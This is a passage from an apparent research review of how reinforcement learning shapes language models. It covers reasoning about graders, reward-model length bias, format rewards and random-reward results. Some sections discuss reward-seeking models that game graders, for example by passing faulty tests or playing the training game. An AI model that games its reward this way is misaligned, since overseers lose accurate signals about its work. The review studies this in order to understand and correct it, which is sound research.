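The term *c* counts only what lowers the score. Sentences about the grader lower it if developers penalise length or if the model runs out of room for the task. Otherwise they may have no effect on *c*. Carlsmith roughly estimates the computation needed in a related case, where a model reasons from some distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. If the model performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and this reasoning takes ten, it uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that a model which simply seeks reward doesn't need this extra reasoning, and guessing whether a grader favours headings may take even less computation. Carlsmith also doubts that differences this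 small always affect training. How much room the model has for reasoning, or when developers stop training, may matter more.

Reasoning may also produce worse work than habit does. Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for love of bricks and the other for a payment at the end. The one who loves bricks is probably better at it, having picked up many small tastes and tricks. Carlsmith puts little weight on this analogy for AI. If the analogy holds, *m* could be below *h*, although a model that reasons about its grader may also be able to use its habits.

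GRPO magnifies the effect of small grader quirks in otherwise tied groups, which can tilt the comparison towards reasoning. If reasoning loses reward through a length penalty in the same group, GRPO magnifies that loss by the same factor. But if it loses reward through an occasional wrong answer, that loss is already a full point, so the quirk's effect grows relative to it. The reward lost by reasoning, *c*, can also be negative. Schoen and Nitishinskaya consider reasoning about feedback broadly useful, and if thinking about hidden tests leads a model to handle an empty list correctly, the reasoning increases reward even when the grader has no quirk.

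### Habits that follow cues

The lasting gain with two opposed graders depends on the model telling them apart. If reasoning identifies the right taste nine times out of ten, something in the prompt must indicate which grader is marking. Perhaps one grader marks code and the other marks letters. The serious objection is that a habit can respond to the same cue. The model can learn to put headings on letters and leave them off code without representing a grader at all. *h* then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 or higher, and the 0.03 gain disappears.

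The objection applies widely, because a model infers everything about its grader from the prompt and what it already knows. So a network could in principle learn to map the prompt directly to the preferred answer. Meinke mentions the extreme case of a model that memorises a table of good actions for every training environment.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a more realistic version. Their general principle is that a pattern of computation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it. They apply this to a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that only wants its code to pass the correct tests misses the maximum reward, because it could score more by also passing the faulty tests and raising the reward model's score.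 Thinking about reward would lead it to do both. A "kludge" of separate drives and rote behaviours, such as passing any faulty tests and writing in the style that the reward model scores highly, would earn the same reward, so training would favour the two equally.

A model that relies on separate habits has no response to cues that training hasn't covered. Some cues are rare, and a habit has little chance to form for a grader that appears once in ten thousand prompts. Other cues are new. A prompt may say that a retired copy-editor will judge the answer, and a model that never saw one in training can still guess that it should avoid exclamation marks. Cues can also combine in new ways. If the preferred layout depends on both the grader and the task, ten kinds of each require up to a hundred separate habits. A model that understands the graders and the tasks could work out many of these combinations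 without having seen them.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect training to reward this flexibility. When a model has no habit suited to an environment but can identify what would score well, the update strengthens the more general pattern. They compare this to language models learning general rules of text as well as memorising passages. A general rule helps on many more passages, so more of the updates strengthen it. But they note that this might not happen, because developers may use only a few reward functions, perhaps one fixed reward model and some test suites, and a separate drive for each could then earn the maximum reward.

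How common unfamiliar cues must be for reasoning about the grader to help depends on whether the model does it on every prompt. Suppose habits satisfy the grader 98 percent of the time on familiar prompts, with or without reasoning. On unfamiliar prompts *h* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.9, with *b* and *c* as before. A model that reasons on every prompt gains 0.04 on each unfamiliar one but loses 0.01 on every prompt, so it benefits overall only if more than a quarter of prompts are unfamiliar. A model that reasons only when a prompt looks unfamiliar has a net gain of 0.03 on each of those prompts and loses nothing on the rest, so it benefits even if unfamiliar prompts are rare. Under these conditions, the model is therefore most likely to keep reasoning about the grader only occasionally and to rely on habits for familiar prompts.

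This also limits what one can conclude when a model's chain of thought on ordinary prompts never mentions a grader. The same model might reason about its grader at length when it encounters an odd file name or unusual instructions.

### Training against many graders

A developer who worries about one grader's preferences may train with several graders, so that no single preference is always rewarded. This weakens each habit, but it may also make it more useful for the model to infer what the current grader prefers. Habits need repetition, and each habit gets less of it when there are many graders.

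Suppose a habit for one grader takes 50 prompts to form, and training has 10,000 prompts. With ten equally common graders, the model lacks the right habit for 500 prompts, or 5 percent of training. With a thousand graders, it sees each one only ten times, so it never forms a habit specific to any of them. If the model can infer a new grader's preferences from the prompt, it has an advantage throughout training.

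Simulations in *Physics of RL* gave a similar result. Meinke varied the number of training environments from 1 to 10,000 and looked for the "critical diversity", the smallest number at which reward-seeking reasoning becomes common by the end of training. The rarer the reasoning was at the start, the more environments it took. The relation was close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so some level of diversity was enough even for very rare reasoning. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions that reasoning about reward starts with an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the local skills do.

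Meinke calls several of the assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models. One of those assumptions is that getting better at a task without reasoning about reward does nothing for performance when the model does reason about it. A commenter on the post asked for a cost term, noting that reasoning which only relies on local skill in every environment shouldn't be worth learning. The cost *c* is such a term, and it matters most where the habits are already good.

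Even Turner, the most sceptical of these writers about models that pursue reward, accepts that varied training tasks could have an effect. If a model has to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks may reinforce thoughts about reward, while only mazes reinforce skill at mazes. Turner adds that this kind of training selects just as strongly for models that simply do the rewarded activities. Variety therefore favours reasoning about the grader only where habits get less reward than that reasoning does.

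The model must also be able to guess the graders' preferences. If a thousand graders each have an arbitrary preference that nothing in the prompt or the model's general knowledge points to, the model can't infer them, and *m* is no higher than *h*. For example, the model can easily guess that a grader described as busy prefers short answers, but not that a reward model prefers semicolons because of an accident in its training.

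Developers can use this to get the benefit of variety without the drawback. If they draw one of the two opposed graders at random for each prompt and remove every clue to which one it is, *m* falls to 0.5 along with *h*. Grader reasoning then loses 0.01, and headings bring no gain on average either. Assigning one grader to code and another to letters has the opposite effect, because the task reveals the grader. Random assignment doesn't remove preferences that the graders share. Cao and colleagues' judges partly agreed on which attributes to favour, so a mixed panel would still reward some features consistently, and a model could learn those as habits.

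Some tasks reveal what kind of grader will score them, no matter how carefully developers hide its name. If a math problem asks for the final number in a box, a program almost certainly checks the box. A model with a habit of boxing its answers can handle that case without reasoning about the grader. Open-ended tasks are harder because the request hints at several possible graders with conflicting preferences.

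### When reasoning neither helps nor costs

Suppose the habit now earns as much reward as reasoning about the grader, so that *m* equals *h*, and nobody penalises the extra reasoning. Training then neither increases nor reduces grader reasoning on average, so how much remains depends largely on how much there was at the start.

The starting amount matters before that point too. Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the rate for reasoning given above, training reinforces a pattern found in 10 percent of samples about nine times as strongly as an equally useful pattern found in 1 percent. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer" and finds that what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first. A model that starts out reasoning about the grader often, perhaps because its developers trained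 it on another model's chains of thought, could keep much of that reasoning after it stops being useful.

Theorists disagree about which behaviour training favours when two earn the same reward. Cotra leans towards expecting models to play the training game even when honesty earns exactly as much, but leaves the defence of that view for elsewhere. Turner argues that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it. If a model earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

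Mallen and Shlegeris note that a single general motive might take fewer of the network's parameters than a large collection of habits, which would favour reasoning about reward, but that habits are faster, which would favour the collection. The order of events can also matter. A model that is penalised for trying a trick early on may never try the subtler version that would have earned reward, so two runs with the same grader could produce different behaviour. They also observe that current language models still behave much as pretraining left them, even after reinforcement learning. This is a reason to take seriously how much a model reasons about the grader at the start of training, and to be cautious about any argument that considers only which strategy earns the most reward.

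With only a few samples per prompt, reasoning about the grader will sometimes appear in the better answers by chance and sometimes in the worse ones, so training will sometimes reinforce it and sometimes discourage it. These effects average out to zero across runs but don't cancel exactly in any one run. If developers use a drift penalty, it would hold the reasoning near its starting level.

A model with a habit of writing headings and a model that infers the grader's taste can't be told apart by their scores, because both write the same headings. Changing the grader can separate them. If both models learn that the new grader dislikes headings, the one with the habit keeps writing them and the other leaves them out. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) says motives matter for this reason, since models that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently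 afterwards. Because a chain of thought may leave out what a model believes about its grader, researchers at OpenAI measure the grader gap between copies of a model taught opposite beliefs.

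## Preference for longer answers

Reward models often score longer answers higher, and this preference begins in the comparisons they are trained on. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer of two answers was labeled better in three public datasets. The longer answer won 55.7 percent of the time in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions; 59.6 percent in Stack, where the better technical answer is the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange; and 63.1 percent in RLCD, where a language model wrote both answers, one under a prompt meant to make it worse.

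These majorities are modest, but the scores from reward models trained on this preference data closely tracked length. When the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean the score rises in a straight line with length. The averages for Stack and RLCD were 0.55 and 0.67.

A weak association can become a strong preference when the reward model has learned little else. Almost every pair of answers differs in length, so almost every comparison affects how the model scores length. Factual errors appear in fewer pairs, and recognising them takes knowledge. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5 percent of held-out choices. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the gap between the two answers' scores on each training pair over several passes through the data. The gap stayed near zero on most pairs.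 When one answer came to score much higher than the other, it was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the preferred answer in the data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that more data with the same bias toward length wouldn't remove the problem, because the model would only learn the bias more precisely.

### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues then used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter LLaMA models against the three reward models. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared scores before and after training within each bucket. Any gain within a bucket must have come from something other than length.

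| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2 percent figure for WebGPT is uncertain because answers grew so much during training that few from before and after fell into the same length bucket. With a stronger drift penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15.1 percent, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

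The last row of the table comes from a run with no learned reward model. The reward was

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when an answer has exactly *L* tokens. *L* was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reward contains no information about what an answer says, yet the resulting models won about as often as those trained on human or synthetic preferences. The judges in these contests were themselves language models and may have favoured length. That can't be the whole explanation, however. On WebGPT, the length-trained model averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of the time, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48 percent. Training for length had changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the drift penalty, which makes repetitive padding costly and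 so may push the model towards more descriptive text.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found weaker correlations on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers from the AI company Anthropic. Score and length correlated at 0.39 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for one built on LLaMA and 0.18 for one built on Alpaca. Answers lengthened in the opposite order during training, by 34 percent for the Alpaca model, 7 percent for LLaMA and 2 percent for BLOOMZ. The three models had different starting points, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a correlation measured on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts how much training will lengthen answers.

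To reduce this effect, they trained a large and a small reward model together and added their outputs. The small model learned faster and had random noise added to its input, so it could learn little beyond crude features such as length. Because it accounted for length, there was less pressure on the large model to learn it. They then used only the large model to score answers in training. The correlations fell to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15, and the Alpaca model's answers grew by 14 percent instead of 34.

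### The preference has partly reversed

Developers of newer reward models have curated their data to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available reward models to see whether this worked. Four were recent models that scored close to the best on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Three of these were from the Skywork family and one was from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

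The researchers collected a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171 for each of a set of school mathematics problems. They then had a language model rewrite each correct answer to be two or three times as long without changing the result, which raised the average to 477 words. A reward model unaffected by padding would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at either length.

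| Reward model | Picks the concise correct answer | Picks the padded correct answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones at ordinary lengths, and it picked the padded answer. The four newer models penalized length instead. They often scored a wrong answer above a correct one because the correct one was long, which is an error on substance, even if marking down unrequested padding is defensible.

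The same newer models still appear to favour length when the measurement is less controlled. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores correlated with length at 0.27. That figure covers answers that differ in question and content, so longer answers may have scored higher because they contained more of what the user wanted.

The study covered several biases besides length. When a correct answer began by expressing doubt, the five models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. All five also favoured some positions in a list of options, agreed too readily with users' mistakes and slightly preferred the style of particular language models.

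### Four ways to correct it

The simplest correction subtracts points for every token. Singhal and colleagues tried a version scaled to the spread of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, still more than the original 59. The penalised model lost to the unpenalised one in 56 percent of comparisons. Changing the data sometimes worked better. When the researchers balanced Stack so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.55 to −0.09. The model trained on the balanced data averaged 148 tokens and beat the standard one 57 percent of the time. Balancing WebGPT left its reward model barely better than chance, at 52.6 percent accuracy, and balancing RLCD hardly changed the correlation. Because changes to PPO never stopped answers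 from getting longer, Singhal and colleagues concluded that most of the growth came from the reward models.

A penalty can also move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a Skywork reward model, with the reward

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. They ran four seeds at each of three settings of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 8 cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues'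 explanation is that hedging takes words and reward models mark it down, so a model under pressure to be brief drops its hedges first. This accounts for the confidence better than for the loss of accuracy, which the experiment doesn't trace to a particular change in the answers.

A flat penalty also assumes that every extra token raises the reward by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They found that the reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

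A method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 uses such a curve to correct scores. It estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it from the score of each answer of that length, without retraining the reward model. Fein and colleagues tested the method on answers to AlpacaEval prompts. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to about 0.12, and the correlation was now negative for the four newer models.

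A length correction fitted across different kinds of prompt can penalise length even when the reward model is indifferent to it. For example, such a reward model might give 600-word essays an average score of 8 and 50-word answers to quick factual questions an average score of 4. Across both kinds of prompt, the score rises by 4 points over 550 words. Subtracting that slope lowers an essay's score by about 0.7 points for every extra 100 words, although the reward model doesn't score longer essays higher than shorter ones. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correction would penalise the model in training for length. Fein and colleagues used each corrected reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems. The correction lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1 to 61.2 percent on average, and by 3.6 percentage points for the AllenAI model.

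Zhao and colleagues use their curve differently, retraining the reward model on the original preferences with an added term that penalises any correlation between its scores and the curve's predictions. Training alternates between the reward model and the network that fits the curve, eight steps each, so the curve is updated as the reward model changes. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias in judges of answers about images as accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, minus accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. A grader that always picked the longer answer would score 100 points. By this measure, the bias fell from 23.8 points to 7.9 for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B and from 33.2 to 2.7 for one built on Gemma2-9B. A plain length penalty reduced the bias only to 20.8 and 27.6 points. The fitted curve changed overall accuracy by less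 than a point. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, the average length of the chosen answer fell from 148 tokens to 125 for Qwen and from 179 to 123 for Gemma, and the length-corrected win rates rose.

Wang and colleagues start from a causal definition. A reward model is free of length bias if its score would stay the same had the answer been a different length and otherwise unchanged. Nobody can easily produce such a matched answer for every example, so they enforce a weaker condition that follows from the definition, namely that scores should be distributed in the same way at every length. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual training loss for every pair of bins whose distributions differ:

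$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

*P_m* is the distribution of scores in bin *m*, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. One variant applies the penalty to preferred and rejected answers separately, so that it doesn't penalize the reward model when preferred answers are in fact longer. In PPO training of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, both variants gave higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Larger values of λ moved shorter answers up the ranking. Wang and colleagues present these results as curves and don't give a figure for the remaining length bias. Even when the distributions are equal, length can still affect an individual answer's score.

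Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's activations. They take the activations at the last token of many padded answers and many concise ones, average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction *p* along which the two kinds of answer separate. Before the reward model computes its score from an activation *h*, they remove the part that lies along this direction:

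$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

On the padded mathematics answers, the difference shrank from +34.2 points to +0.8 for DeBERTa and from −13.9 to −3.1 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Larger differences remained for AllenAI-Llama-8B (−6.4) and Skywork-Llama-8B (−5.5). Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Among answers to the same mathematics problem, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Subtracting the curve had raised it to 0.096.

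The result also shows that these reward models represent verbosity in a simple way. In the four newer ones, a linear classifier could separate padded from concise answers almost perfectly. After the researchers removed one direction, a new classifier did little better than chance on AllenAI-Llama-8B, though it still had some success on the smallest Skywork model. For open-ended prompts, the researchers had to find a new direction instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a single edit may not cover every task. They tested the edit only by having reward models choose among finished answers, so it is unknown whether it would still work against a model trained to exploit any remaining bias.

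### Growth that the grader didn't ask for

Answers can also grow under a grader with no preference about length, because of how the training loss treats long answers. In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, |y|:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{A}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A method without the division would make the same update if the answer's advantage were *A*/|y|. Take a group with one correct answer out of four, where each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. A wrong answer of 200 tokens then gets a downward push of 0.0029, and one of 2,000 tokens gets a push of 0.00029. The push against the long answer is ten times weaker, so wrong answers tend to become longer. Among correct answers the effect is reversed, because shorter ones get a larger upward push. A plain 0/1 checker therefore acts like a grader that prefers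 long wrong answers and short right ones. Dr. GRPO removes this effect by dropping the division by length.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It has a related problem because the quantity it compares is a sum over tokens, which can grow with the length of the answer. Zhao and colleagues mention a variant, SamPO, that normalises this sum per token.

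Extra length is sometimes useful, as when a model learns to check its arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that some prompts ask for a long answer. A correction that removed all effect of length from every reward model's scores would therefore leave part of the task unrewarded.

Average answer length can rise during training under any of the three explanations, so each needs its own test. Rewriting an answer at a new length with the same content, as Fein and colleagues did, isolates the grader's preference for length. Using the same grader to train with and without the division by length isolates the effect of the loss. Cutting the extra text and checking whether the answers get worse tests whether the length was useful.

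### Why a habit is usually enough

Training favors reasoning about the grader only if that reasoning satisfies the quirk so much more often than habit does that *b*(*m* − *h*) exceeds *c*. This is unlikely when the grader always prefers longer answers. Any group of sampled answers varies in length, so training can reinforce the longer ones from the first batch, even if the model never reasons about the grader. In Meinke's toy model, training strengthens a habit at a rate proportional to *h*(1 − *h*), which is largest when *h* is 0.5. If a grader rewards answers above the model's current median length, half of the samples already qualify, so *h* starts at 0.5 and the habit grows fastest at the beginning.

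The habit can also get close to its limit. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT and Stack runs, answer lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so almost every answer had grown. A preference for brevity is just as easy to satisfy. The NVIDIA model rewarded for staying under 4,000 tokens exceeded that length on only about one AIME answer in fifty, so it could have earned almost no extra reward by reasoning further about the grader.

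Even a reward for length that levels off doesn't favour reasoning about the grader. If the score flattens at around 100 tokens, as in Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve, a model that habitually writes somewhat more than that gets most of the available reward. The length-only reward peaked at a fixed target, and the models moved towards it even though the reward was a formula that did not depend on the question. Of the preferences a grader might have, a constant preference for length is therefore the weakest case for reasoning about the grader.

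The case is stronger if a judge rewards length on some tasks and brevity on others. Fein and colleagues found small examples of this. Among answers to the same prompt, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores had a correlation with length of +0.088 on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests and −0.024 on mathematics problems. The signs were reversed for AllenAI-Llama-8B, at −0.061 and +0.030. A fixed habit of writing long or short answers would therefore not suit either grader on both tasks.

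But the prompt shows which task it is, so a model's length habit can vary with the task. Language models already write more when asked for travel advice than when asked for a sum, so training only has to adjust an existing difference. Length also has little bearing on scores in these examples, where a correlation of 0.088 means that it accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation among answers to one prompt. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't increase that share, because it scales all the variation by the same factor.

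Reasoning about the grader would help more if two judges wanted different lengths for the same request and an unfamiliar line in the prompt described the judge. Without such a clue, the model has only its general knowledge of graders, which may mislead it. In much of the published research, reward models give higher scores to long answers. A model that acted on this belief would have been right about DeBERTa on Fein and colleagues' padded mathematics answers, but wrong about the four newer reward models. In the inequality, *m* would be below *h* for a model that had simply learned from its scores to be brief.

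These studies of length measured lengths, scores, accuracy and win rates. None examined whether the trained models reasoned about the grader or represented what it would reward. Most of the models were small chat models that answer directly, so they had no separate chain of thought in which they could have mentioned the grader's preference for length.

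## Required answer formats and format rewards

A program that checks answers must find the answer before comparing it with a key. Models write paragraphs of working, so developers tell the model where to put its result, and the program looks there. Layout then affects the score even if nobody cares about it otherwise. Developers usually state the required format in the prompt, whereas a model can learn a reward model's length preference only from the scores it receives.

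### From text to score

The standard recipe comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. The prompt for R1-Zero told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For mathematics, the model also had to give the final result in a fixed form, such as a box. DeepSeek then added two rewards with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward comes from the answer key or, for code, the tests. DeepSeek gave the format reward for keeping the reasoning inside its tags, so that people could find and study it.

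Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided-RLVR*, describe the checking in more detail. Their reward for mathematics works in five steps:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason inside one pair of tags, put a numerical answer inside another, write fractions and formulas in LaTeX (a typesetting language) and finish with an end marker. It also gives an example.
2. Once the model has answered, a text-search pattern pulls out whatever is between the answer tags.
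3. The program compares this text with the key, ignoring capital letters. Where it can, it also reads both as numbers and accepts a small difference.
4. A separate check looks for the two pairs of tags and takes off points for any text after them.
5. The program multiplies the correctness and format scores by fixed weights and adds them.

Format counts twice in this recipe. An answer outside the tags earns no format points, and because the search pattern finds nothing, it earns no correctness points either. If each part is worth one point, the scores are:

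| | Answer inside the tags | Answer outside the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 |

The search pattern alone only withholds credit from answers outside the tags, so it never scores a wrong answer above a correct one. With a format reward added, a wrong answer inside the tags scores higher (1) than a correct one outside them (0). Lowering the format weight narrows that gap but can't close it. The grader therefore ranks answers by correctness only once the model reliably uses the tags.

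A model can learn to use the required tags even from problems it can't solve. If all four sampled answers are wrong and only one has the tags, GRPO gives that one the same advantage it would give a lone correct answer. Once all four have the tags, the format reward no longer affects the update.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum with a more demanding format. The model must argue separately that a statement is true, that it is false and that its truth can't be determined, with formal proofs for the first two, and then choose among the three. The format also shows which tokens belong to which argument, which the training program needs because it gives each argument its own advantage.

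Some format rewards apply to the reasoning itself. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward when training R1:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek tested the effect of a language consistency reward by training a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency held steady, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the lower coding scores because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

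A format check can confirm that a reasoning section exists, but not that the model used it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short at each token and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. On 18 of the tasks, the reasoning scored below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no effect, so the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to write. In such cases, a remark about the grader in the chain of thought would probably change the answer little too.

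### How much of a measured gain is format

Benchmarks have to find answers too, so a model that learns where to put its answer can score higher without solving anything new. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, tested this by training six models with a reward that checked only the format. They used these runs as a baseline for their own method, which rewards a model for confidence in its answer and also never consults the key. Averaging their results over the six models gives these gains, in percentage points:

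| Benchmark | Format reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 5.6 | 8.4 |

The format reward thus produced about half as much improvement as the confidence reward, but it is doubtful that the models were learning format. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward of 0 or 1 chosen by coin flip. Its average across the five benchmarks rose from 50.2 percent to 52.8 percent, the same average as with the format reward. At least for this model, something other than the format check could have caused the gain.

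Random rewards had already produced a larger surprise. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with six kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| Matching the correct answer, on a single training problem | 26.0 |
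| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Containing a boxed expression | 13.8 |

Rewarding format alone produced nearly half the gain that rewarding correct answers did, but less than rewarding answers at random. This is possibly because the model stops learning from a format reward once every answer has a box, while a random reward continues to score some answers higher than others.

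The result depended heavily on the model family. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, random rewards gave Llama and OLMo2 models little benefit or made them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or lowered its accuracy. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the same Qwen model with further training, improved only slightly.

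### Why random rewards helped Qwen

A coin-flip reward is equally likely for correct and wrong answers, so its effects on the model should cancel out over many samples. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from this reward to clipping, which can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Suppose clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20 percent in one round of updates. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an upward push. A downward push loses its effect at 0.72. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but clipping limits only the downward pushes, so likely tokens tend to become likelier. For a token at 0.1, the limits are 0.12 and 0.08, so clipping can stop a push in either direction.

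Qwen already tended to write code as part of its reasoning. Under spurious rewards, the share of its answers with code rose from about 65 to over 90 percent, and accuracy rose along with it, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which models received the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

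*Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse when its questions were wrapped in a chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent without any training. In a critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

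Other work disputes the clipping explanation. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that found that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal and that stronger models outside the Qwen family can gain as well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how predictable a model's choices are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and concludes that such training activates shortcuts to memorised answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers replaced the training problems with random tokens and kept the rewards random. The model's response depended on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so a prompt can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce by chance.

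The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. Reasoning about the grader can't explain the gains from random rewards, because random rewards don't reflect any preference that a model could work out. Those gains also make the 13.8-point gain from the format reward hard to interpret, since some of it may be unrelated to the boxed format.

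*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) isolated the effect of format by scoring the same outputs twice. The study gave multiple-choice questions outside mathematics to four published models that other teams had trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards, and to the seven-billion-parameter models they started from. With answer-finding programs copied from public code, training appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 22.5 points. With a program that accepted a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text, the gain was 4.0 points, which implies that 82 percent of the apparent gain came from where the models wrote their answers. When language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77 percent.

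This share can be much smaller. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe, format accounted for about 2 percent of the gain, with a wide margin of error. The starting model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for it, so there was little room for training to improve its formatting.

### When a format reward discourages useful work

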